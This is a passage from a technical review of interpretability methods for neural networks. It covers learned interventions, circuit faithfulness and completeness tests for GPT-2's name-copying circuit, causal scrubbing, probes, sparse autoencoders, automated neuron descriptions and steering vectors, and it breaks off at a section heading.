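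Much of the excess effect came from changes in attention. In one movie review, copying the whole activation at the verb had about a tenth of the effect of replacing the review, while editing along the direction that DAS found had 86% of it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held every later attention pattern at its original value, 89% of the DAS effect disappeared. The DAS edit had made the last word attend more to the verb, which copying the verb's whole activation did not do.

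Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can fail to show that a learned direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. If copying the whole activation already gives the predicted answer every time, both methods score 100%, no matter how much further the learned direction moves the log odds.

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose that researchers report each learned effect beside the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, alone or together with one other part of the sentence. If the learned effect is larger, they should attribute the difference to the direction learned under the training objective. If only the learned direction has an effect, they shouldn't take it as evidence that the network uses that place for the task. In either case, they should also measure how much of the effect remains when attention is fixed.

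This check takes little compute, at most five runs with an edit per pair of inputs. But it measures the size of an effect, so a wrong direction can pass it. In the three-unit network, the mixed direction has exactly the same effect as copying all three units, and only a comparison with h₁ and h₂ together shows that it is wrong. The check also works best when the predicted answer is the source input's answer. Copying everything from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 29, so the result can't be used to judge an edit that is supposed to give 81.

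### States that no input produces

The copy that set h₂ to 2 put the network in a state that it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that this is common. Suppose a network's activations for one kind of input fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the origin. The same happens with nearly every shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. The paper also reports that DAS and two other common methods all produced activations in language models that differed measurably from natural ones.

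An edited activation unlike any that natural inputs produce is harmless if nothing later in the network responds to the difference, or if later layers depend only on a sign that the edit has not changed. It is misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The paper gives an example with three units, any of which can make the network answer "A". Inputs of class A activate the first or second unit, inputs of class B activate none, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the two classes to a class-B activation makes the network answer "A", but it activates only the third unit, so the result does not show how the network normally recognises class A.

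The same edit can also have effects that a test doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the example, another signal comes from elsewhere in the network. When this signal is weak, the edited network answers "A" as before. When it is 0.8, the edited network answers "C", although no input produces "C" at that strength without the edit. An engineer who had tested the edit only with a weak signal would not expect this.

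One remedy is to train the alignment map with an extra penalty that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial task, maps trained with a version of this penalty also worked better on classes left out of their training.

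*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* acknowledges that the penalty doesn't guarantee that an edit works through the network's normal mechanism. An average of natural activations may not behave like any of them. In the three-unit example, the average of the two class-A activations doesn't make the network output "A". A parasite feature may also move an activation to a value that is common for other inputs, so the edited activation can look entirely normal.

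### Controls for learned interventions

Each of these failures can coexist with a high IIA, and they call for different controls.

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the whole component that contains the part | An effect that depends on leaving the rest of the component unchanged | A wrong direction whose effect is no larger than the whole's |
| Remove the whole subspace that the search selected | A variable that the network doesn't need | A needed variable, if other components compensate |
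| Map where natural inputs lie in the subspace | Two separate directions that the map has joined | Structure outside the subspace |
| Search for an absurd algorithm in the same way | A search flexible enough to fit almost anything | A false account that happens to be more plausible |
| Repeat the search with random weights | An effect that doesn't depend on training | An excess at one place in the trained network |
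| Test the edit on new inputs | A map that has memorised its training pairs | A parasite feature that works on new inputs too |
| Compare edited activations with natural ones | A route that only unnatural activations open | A misleading edit that ends in a natural state |

The removal test has to cover the whole subspace, not just the direction that was copied. In the three-unit network, setting the coordinate along the mixed direction to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0, which makes the direction look necessary. But setting both h₁ and h₂ to 0 leaves the output at 1. Sutter and colleagues avoided this mistake in Llama by removing both dimensions of the plane.

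Testing on new inputs is important for any trained map, but it doesn't remove the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz describe. On new sentence templates for the task with John and Mary, DAS still had a larger effect than replacing the input in all thirteen two-name cases they tested.

Researchers can also trace which components write to a direction and which read from it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in GPT-2's residual stream. The attention heads already known to steer the model away from the repeated name write to it. It is also close (with a cosine of 0.78) to the direction that most affects the heads that copy the right name. These findings are better evidence that the network uses the direction than the 140.7% effect, since a training objective that rewards large effects could have produced that figure even if the network didn't use the direction.

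How many of these controls an engineer needs depends on the purpose of the edit. An engineer who wants to steer a model with the same edit mainly needs to test it on new inputs and in varied contexts, while repairing the model's own computation also requires evidence that the network uses the part being edited when it runs without the edit.

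## What a circuit account licenses

An account of a circuit describes many components at once, and no single intervention tests all of it. In the most studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small uses 26 of its 144 attention heads to complete sentences in which John gives Mary a drink. The same questions about how to test an account arise for circuits in today's much larger models.

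A circuit account can include four claims: the heads in the circuit are enough for the task, the model needs them, each head does the job its label describes, and the circuit will respond as described to untested interventions. Evidence for one of these claims does not necessarily establish the others.

### The heads and how researchers found them

Wang and colleagues propose that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. The table shows what the heads do for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

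| Heads | Number | Proposed job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | 2 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Record at the second "John" where the first one was |
| Induction | 4 | Do the same by finding "went", the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
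| Negative name mover | 2 | Make the name they attend to less likely |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The researchers worked backwards from the output with a method called *path patching*. They ran the model on a sentence about John and Mary, and on the same sentence with three unrelated names. They then copied one head's activation from the second run into the first, but only along the direct route to the output, and held every other head at its activation from the first run. If the log odds of "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the head had to be acting on the output directly rather than through another head.

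The three late heads that stood out put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. When the researchers simulated one of these heads attending to a single name, that name was among the five words the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers, used path patching again to find which heads influence where the name movers attend, and worked back towards the input in the same way.

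### Whether the circuit is enough

*Faithfulness* measures how well the circuit performs when the other heads can't contribute. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. This removes information about which name occurs twice but keeps what all the sentences share, such as the fact that a name should come next.

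Let F(M) be the average log odds of "Mary" over "John" in the full model M, and F(C) the same average when only the circuit C works normally. The faithfulness score is |F(M) − F(C)|, so a lower score is better. F(M) was 3.56 and the score was 0.46, which means the circuit kept 87% of the model's log odds.

This result supports a prediction about replacing the other heads' outputs with those particular averages. It doesn't show that 26 heads could do the task alone, because the researchers left the model's feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which process each position separately, running. The model couldn't do the task when the researchers ablated every MLP after the first layer.

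The score also measures only the choice between two names. GPT-2 gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model, presumably because an answer counts as right only if the model ranks it above every other word. A circuit that explains the log odds between the two names may not explain why the model sometimes ranks a word that isn't a name above both.

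The 87% figure also depends heavily on how the researchers ran the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed one choice at a time. The score fell when they replaced the averages with activations from individual sentences, and when they ablated heads at every position instead of only where the circuit doesn't use them. It rose when they ablated connections between components rather than whole components. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis gave a median well above 100%.

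A score above 100% means the ablated model prefers "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. The ablation must therefore have removed something that normally weakens this preference, so the circuit describes the model incompletely even though it does better than the full model at the task.

A circuit's recovery score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing its log odds by the full model's. Suppose the full model's log odds are 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's are 3.4 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 2.05 for the model and 1.95 for the circuit, a recovery of 95%. Dividing first gives 85% and 500%, which average about 293%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave lower scores than averaging the percentages would have. Miller and colleagues found that recovery varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of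 per cent, so an engineer who knows only the average can't tell what the circuit would do on a particular sentence.

Some of these choices test different claims, so not all the variation is error. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny hand-built transformer that works out what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections matters only because it carries each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing the model uses, but setting it to zero removes the position and breaks the model. The connection is therefore part of the circuit only under zero ablation. Someone who plans to delete heads from GPT-2 also needs to know what happens when the heads' activations are zero. Replacing the activations with averages doesn't test that.

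The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, includes the task with John and Mary. It measures circuits over a range of sizes instead of giving one score to one circuit, and it separates how much of the model's performance they keep from how closely they match the model. A circuit that scores 150% does well on the first measure and badly on the second. For predicting interventions, how closely a circuit matches the model is usually more important.

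Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used formal statistical tests to check whether a circuit is equivalent to the model. If it is, each should outperform the other on about half of all prompts. The circuit for John and Mary failed this test, even though they allowed anything from 40% to 60%. A circuit can fail and still have a high average score, for example if it is slightly worse than the model on every prompt. In an easier test, the circuit was significantly more faithful than random subnetworks with 90% of the model's connections. So the circuit isn't an arbitrary selection of parts, but it can't replace the model.

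### Whether the model needs it

The obvious test of whether a model depends on certain heads is to remove them. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the log odds of the right name fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads had taken over the copying. The negative name movers also lowered the log odds by less than before, and one of them even began to raise them.

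This *compensation* makes the result of an ablation easy to misread. Path patching had found that the name movers had a large direct effect when the other heads were held fixed, so the small drop doesn't show that they contributed nothing in the normal run. But an engineer couldn't stop GPT-2 from copying the name by removing only the name movers. Wang and colleagues suspected that compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *The Hydra Effect* later reported compensation in language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

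Compensation also shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Suppose a model has two separate routes to an answer, either of which is sufficient. A circuit with only one of the routes would be perfectly faithful, but someone who relied on it would wrongly expect the model to fail if that route were removed.

Wang and colleagues therefore define *completeness* by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

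|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In the example with two routes, let K be the route that the circuit includes. Removing it leaves the circuit with nothing, while the model still answers correctly, so the score is large.

There are too many sets to test them all. The score was small for random sets of heads and for whole classes such as the name movers. But when the researchers searched for sets that maximised it, they found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original log odds. The account therefore predicts the effects of some ablations well and others very badly. The sets that caused the worst errors mixed heads from different classes in ways that were hard to interpret.

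A circuit can score well on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others had a faithfulness score of 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit (lower is better). But removing random sets or whole classes of heads from the smaller circuit quickly showed that it was incomplete.

*Minimality* tests for the opposite mistake, which is to include heads that do nothing. For each head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which

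|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. The set K is needed because a backup head may matter only after the name movers have gone. Every head in the circuit passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's original log odds.

Shi and colleagues applied a stricter standard to the connections. They added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them, an effect that should be small. Some connections in the original circuit had no more effect than that, and about 20% of the circuit's connections could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

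Shi and colleagues also tested whether any relevant information remained after they removed the whole circuit. If none did, the damaged model's scores would be statistically independent of the full model's. The scores were still related, so the circuit failed this test as well. Circuits in two hand-built transformers passed all the strict tests, which suggests that the standards can be met. But the researchers didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

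Removing the circuit did more damage than removing a random set of connections of the same size, which is evidence that the model relies on it. The size of the damage is harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues removed the circuit by replacing its activations with ones from altered prompts, and this had a larger effect than doing the same to the entire model. More damage therefore doesn't always mean that an ablation has removed more of the mechanism.

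### Whether the labels are right

A list of heads can pass all these tests even if every label is wrong, because the tests never use the labels. To check a label, researchers have to derive a specific prediction from it.

Wang and colleagues did this best for the S-inhibition heads. They suspected these heads send the name movers two signals, one about the repeated name and one about where it first appeared. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signals would mean "avoid John" and "avoid the second name". To separate them, the researchers built sentences that changed one signal at a time and copied the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The table shows the resulting log odds of the right name.

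| Signal about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The formula 2.31p + 0.99n fits the log odds in the table well, where p is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and n is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. With both signals reversed, it gives −3.30, close to the measured −3.16. Position has a larger effect than the name, and reversing it is enough to make "John" the more likely answer. An engineer could use the formula to choose an edit to these heads on similar sentences.

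The evidence for some other labels is weaker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they skipped several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. The label "induction" could also mislead someone who knows these heads from other tasks. An induction head normally promotes the word that came after the current word last time, so after the second "John" it would promote "went". In this circuit, later heads instead use its output to locate the first "John".

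Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a way to test all the labels in an account together. It uses what each label implies about which inputs a component should treat alike. For example, if someone claims that one part of a network computes the carry when the network adds two numbers, that part should treat alike any pairs of numbers that produce the same carry.

1. The researcher writes the account as a diagram of variables and matches each variable to a part of the network.
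2. The researcher picks a reference input, such as 27 + 64, which has a carry of 1.
3. For the part labelled "carry", a computer picks another input at random that also has a carry of 1, such as 38 + 55.
4. It repeats this for whatever feeds into that part, choosing a fresh input each time that matches only on the relevant variable.
5. For any part that the account treats as irrelevant, it uses the activation from a completely random input.
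6. The computer runs the network with all these replacements and repeats the process for many reference inputs.

If the account is right, the network should perform as well as before. In this example, it should still answer 91, even though its activations come from a mix of different sums. An interchange intervention usually tests whether an answer changes as predicted, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether it stays the same.

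Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the original performance and 0% is the performance with shuffled answers, partial versions of their account scored 88% and 84%. The full version scored only 72%, because a more detailed account allows more replacements. Even 72% is less impressive than it sounds, because the loss was about 1.22, worse than the loss of about 0.57 that a model could achieve by giving every sequence the same probability of being balanced.

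The first account of induction heads in another small model scored 35%. A revised account that allowed for three consecutive words instead of one, and for several extra routes through the model, scored 86%. For the circuit with John and Mary, one of the method's developers later called the results "mediocre" and regretted having thought that the meaning of such percentages was clear. That assessment is a reason to treat the three-step story as a rough description of GPT-2's computation.

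A high score can be misleading too. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example with two binary inputs, where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model outputs its first input, so it is wrong half the time. If someone claims that it outputs the second input, causal scrubbing replaces each pair of inputs with a random pair that has the same second input. The model's answers become random but are still wrong half the time, so the false account gets a perfect score. Comparing the answers for each pair before and after scrubbing would reveal the error, because some improve while others get worse.

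Causal scrubbing also can't show which of two properties a component detects if they always occur together in the data. An account that leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, may score too well because the test disrupts those components. An account in which every detail of the input matters allows no replacements, so it passes automatically.

Causal scrubbing, like interchange interventions, only copies activations between runs, so it is poor evidence of what happens when someone sets a component to a chosen value.

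### New interventions and changed prompts

Wang and colleagues used their account to design prompts that should cause errors. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, it should do worse when both names are repeated. So they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the introduction of the two names and the sentence in which John gives something to someone.

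When a sentence containing another "Mary" was added, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences, and the log odds fell from 3.55 to 1.23. Adding another "John" instead reduced the errors to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause them. The circuit account had correctly identified the added "Mary" as a harmful change.

But the model still preferred "Mary" more than three-quarters of the time, even though the three steps, taken literally, imply that it would discard both names and have nothing left to output. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original sentences, and Wang and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover this. They also admit that people could have found such prompts without knowing about the circuit. So the account supports the prediction that repeating "Mary"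 will hurt performance, but it doesn't support predictions about how much or how each head will respond.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for caution about such predictions, though it isn't about circuits. The study tested how well AI agents could predict the effect of prompt edits on a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript.

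### Tracing a substitute model

Finding the circuit for John and Mary took a lot of manual work. *Attribution graphs*, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, automate much of the search and use features instead of whole heads. They belong to a family of methods that Barez and colleagues call circuit discovery with replacement models.

Researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a chosen prompt, they hold the model's attention patterns fixed and add a correction for the substitute's errors, so the final output matches the original model's. The remaining steps are simple sums, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributes to each later feature. They keep only the strongest contributions.

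Because of the correction, the substitute would give the right output on this prompt even if its features were nothing like the model's own computation, so the matching output is not evidence for the graph. Researchers get that evidence next, by changing the proposed features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph implies. In one case, Anthropic's researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had a step for Texas between Dallas and Austin, and when the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

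This is good evidence about that prompt, since the graph implied a specific new answer. But each graph describes a single prompt, and the model may use a different mechanism to reach the same answer on another prompt.

Fixing the attention patterns also leaves out part of the explanation. In GPT-2, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend. The original kind of attribution graph could show that the model copied "Mary" from earlier in the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary" instead of "John". It would therefore omit the step an engineer would need to change to make the model choose "John".

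### What a statistical guarantee covers

All these scores come from a limited number of runs, and researchers often check the results as they go and stop when the score looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* describes Asiaee's method for attaching a guarantee to a score that remains valid even when researchers do this.

The researcher first has to specify a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions, and a score Y between 0 and 1 for each run. The quantity of interest is the average score

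θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input drawn from D and I is an intervention drawn from Π. If the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance, a standard inequality by Hoeffding shows that 738 runs are enough to estimate θ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This no longer holds if the researcher keeps looking and stops at a favourable moment, because each look is another chance to be misled by luck.

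One solution treats the test as a series of bets. To test whether the true average is some value m, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(Y − m),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the run. If m really is the average, these bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. A researcher can therefore reject m whenever the total reaches 20, no matter how often they have looked. Suppose m is 0.9, λ stays at 0.5 and every run scores 1. The money then grows by 5% per run and passes 20 after 62 runs.

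In the experiments, the betting method needed 64 runs to certify an average score of at least 0.9 for an explanation that always agreed with the network. A version of Hoeffding's method that also allows repeated checking needed 889. The betting method needs fewer runs because it takes advantage of how little the scores vary.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. If they choose an intervention with probability q instead of its intended probability Π, they multiply its score by Π/q so the result still estimates the original average. If they test many circuits and report the best one, they need a stricter threshold for each, since one may look good by chance.

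Asiaee applied the method to several circuits for the task with John and Mary. Each run started from an altered prompt and restored the circuit's activations from the original prompt. The score was the share of the original log odds recovered. It took 102 runs to establish with 95% confidence that a circuit of 13 heads had an average score of at least 0.9, and 110 runs to establish the same for a circuit with only the three name movers.

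That second result gives only a narrow guarantee, because the name movers' activations from the original run already encode "Mary", and restoring them supplies the answer directly. The test doesn't depend on how that answer was computed, so it would give much the same result if every claim about the duplicate token and S-inhibition heads were false. The method also counts any score above 1 as 1, so it can't detect a circuit that overshoots the model's own preference. These scores aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' 87%, which came from ablating everything outside the circuit.

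The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of runs. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and compared the smaller network with the original while swapping activations between images. When each remaining unit's activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify at least 90% agreement. When the chance was 50%, the networks agreed only 69% of the time.

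Both figures are correct, because θ is an average over the interventions the researcher specified. Like IIA, this average can hide a kind of intervention on which the explanation always fails, and more runs provide no evidence about interventions that the distribution excludes. A guarantee for sentences where only John's name is repeated therefore doesn't cover the passages where Mary's name is repeated too, and a guarantee for copied activations doesn't cover setting a head to zero. An engineer planning a particular repair has to include edits of that kind in Π before running the test.

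## What a feature account licenses

Attribution graphs describe a model in terms of features, which researchers label. When they label a feature "Texas", they are also claiming that a particular direction in activation space represents Texas. Someone who has found "the sentiment direction" may want to use it to make a model's film reviews kinder. Whether the label justifies that edit depends on what "represents" means and which experiments support the label.

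### Three conditions for representing a property

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and pairs each with an experiment. The conditions concern a model's activations, a property such as the subject's grammatical number, and a task such as choosing the verb.

- *Information*: the activations carry information about the property. To test this, train a probe.
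- *Use*: the model uses that information for the task. To test this, erase the information and check whether the model gets worse at the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activations can be wrong about the property. To test this, take a case where the model fails, correct the activation, and check whether the output improves.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

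Information has a precise measure. If Z is the property and h the activation, the information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. But *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out that tree rings also carry information about a tree's age, and no cognitive system has to be involved.

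The edit used to test for Use has to make every plausible probe for number less certain, because the model may read number differently from any single probe. It also has to leave probes for other properties almost unchanged, because scrambling the sentence's syntax could also make the model choose the wrong verb.

The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "The man with the children". Erasing the number information should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1% after the edit, the edit has changed the tense, but the number information is still there.

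Nobody can check every probe and every other property, so Harding treats the test as an ideal that real experiments approximate, for example by training several probes and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size. Hao and Linzen's comparison with random dimensions in BERT was a control of this kind.

To illustrate Misrepresentation, Harding imagines that BERT gives "John danced waltzes across the room" a low probability of being grammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can change the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun. If the explanation is right, this should raise the probability. The researcher should also check that the probes classified the word as a verb before the edit, since a strong push towards "noun" might improve the answer for some other reason.

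This last condition is controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success or failure by themselves. It also favours an account that doesn't depend on a chosen task. A forum post, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, asks what could make an activation wrong by the model's own standards if the model is predicting the next word well. Harding avoids this question by fixing the task first and judging activations relative to it. That is enough for an engineer who wants to repair a model, and correcting an activation is the closest of the three tests to a repair.

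### Probes

A probe tests only Information. If a classifier reads sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, Joshi and colleagues would accept "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12" but not "layer 12 computes sentiment". They note that probes identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but that similar probes can learn random labels. Some of a probe's success may therefore come from what the probe has memorised.

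A probe can also pick out the wrong direction to edit, even if the model does use the property. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each review:

- h₁ = sentiment + length
- h₂ = length

Later layers compute sentiment, which is 1 or −1, as h₁ − h₂, and they take length from h₂. A probe that learns the same formula for sentiment is always right, and its direction is (1, −1). A negative review of length 2 has the activation (1, 2). Adding (1, −1) gives (2, 1), which the probe classifies as positive, but this also lowers h₂ from 2 to 1, so the rest of the model computes with a shorter length. Changing only the sentiment requires adding (2, 0), which isn't in the probe's direction.

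Errors of this kind may be one reason why steering with a probe's direction can fail. Joshi and colleagues cite Tan and colleagues (2024) for an example of directions that a probe reads accurately but that don't reliably change behaviour when used for steering.

A probe can succeed even when no edit to the activation can reproduce the effect of a change to the input. In *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, Sun (2026) gives the example of a network that receives two values, u and v, and keeps only u. A probe can read u perfectly. But swapping u and v in the input would make the network store v, and an edit can't recover v from an activation that holds only u.

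### Sparse autoencoders

A probe needs someone to choose the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, by learning to rebuild each activation x as a sum,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m,

where the d's are fixed directions and most of the z's are 0 for any given input. Each direction is a candidate feature. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 directions for a layer of Gemma 2 in which each activation has 2,304 numbers.

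A good reconstruction supports one modest intervention, replacing the activation with its reconstruction. The output should change little, but researchers have to check this because even a small error may lie along a direction that affects the output. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses these feature directions, since a different set may reconstruct the activations equally well.

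Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. Each activation had 100 numbers, about 20 features were active at a time, and some features were much more common than others. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An engineer who trusted these autoencoders because of their reconstruction would have edited the wrong directions most of the time.

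Nobody knows the true features of real models, so the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions. In some versions, the directions stayed at or near their random starting values. In others, the weights that determine when each feature is active were random. The ordinary autoencoders scored only slightly higher, with 0.90 against 0.87 for how well a written description predicted a feature's activity, and 0.72 against 0.69 for how well single features matched known concepts.

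The most surprising result came from RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it. The partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

The partly random autoencoders were less restricted than that description suggests. Their directions had to stay close to their starting values but could still move to a cosine of 0.8 with them. A direction that moved that far could have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its starting direction, while unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1, so the autoencoders could still learn a lot. Even so, the result means that a good score on RAVEL is poor evidence that training has found the model's own features. The score is still good evidence about the edits themselves, and an engineer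 who only wants to make edits like those in the benchmark could use either kind of autoencoder.

Other edits may work less well. Korznikov and colleagues also cite evidence, including results from the steering benchmark AxBench, that sparse autoencoders do poorly in practical applications.

### Automatically written descriptions

When there are tens of thousands of features to label, researchers usually ask a language model to write the labels. The model reads the texts that activate a feature most and writes a description. It then uses only the description to predict which new texts activate the feature. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), each test had ten texts that activated a neuron and ten that didn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in a network designed to be interpretable averaged 0.866, compared with 0.565 in an ordinary one.

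These scores depend on the choice of test texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported much lower scores on random fragments than on a mixture of random fragments and those that activated the feature most strongly.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a false description of a neuron can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test examined in the paper used the five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the random texts will expose the mistake.

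"Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons" audited 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all chosen from the 0.6% with the highest scores. The neurons activated on only 64% of the words and phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words and phrases that activated them fitted. A neuron described as responding to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, but did activate in another sentence about Philadelphia.

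Descriptions were even less useful for guiding interventions. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that depend on a particular concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", and picked the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept. They copied those neurons' activations from a run on another prompt and checked whether the answer changed to the other prompt's answer. On most tasks, this worked about as well as copying the same number of random neurons. It worked better than that on tasks involving numbers, but the descriptions were still a poor guide.

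Despite this failure, the concepts may still have affected these neurons, and observation can still help in choosing where to intervene. When the researchers instead picked neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words in the test prompts, the copies worked far better. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers again relied only on observation, but they observed activity on the prompts that mattered for the task, a detail the written descriptions had lost. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough, so individual neurons may be the wrong parts to label.

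A description can be accurate even when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions' scores overlapped with those from the trained model. Scores fell close to chance only in a separate control, where the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input representation with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

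Features in a random network can probably score well on descriptions because the network still responds consistently to each word. A feature that activates only on the word "music" is easy to describe, whether or not the network can use information about music. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models tended to respond to one or a few words, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety. Scores separated trained from random networks better in small models, and other researchers have found clear differences in models trained on chess. So a description score can be informative, but only when compared with the score for a random version of the same network.

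### Steering

Steering changes a model's activation h to h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets its strength. If adding a "positive sentiment" vector makes a model write kinder reviews, that supports using the same vector at similar strengths on similar prompts. Probes and descriptions don't test the effect of changing the activation, so they don't provide this evidence.

The result doesn't show that v is the model's own sentiment direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the later layers read only the sum 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. Adding (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1.25) or (1, 0.5) raises this sum by exactly 1, so all three vectors steer equally well, though they differ in their effects on anything else that reads a₁ or a₂. Steering also doesn't test Use, because an added vector can affect the output by a route that the model doesn't normally take, as happens with the spurious directions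 that DAS sometimes finds. To test Use, researchers have to remove the information.

Steering is a soft intervention, so its effect also depends on where each activation starts. If a model writes a positive sentence whenever its sentiment coordinate is above 0, adding 2 will change a review that starts at −1 but not one that starts at −4. An engineer who knows only the average effect can't tell which reviews will change.

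Judging an edit by how closely it resembles a natural change is also risky. When Sun studied the effect of rotating an image's hue, a random rotation of the activations could score higher on a geometric measure of similarity than a rotation fitted to real examples, even though the random one destroyed the network's later behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues suggest checks that would bring steering closer to being evidence that a network represents a property. The steering vector should work on new kinds of text, and its effect should be specific to the intended property. Ideally, it should also combine with other edits in the way a causal model of the network predicts.

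### Wording a claim to fit its evidence

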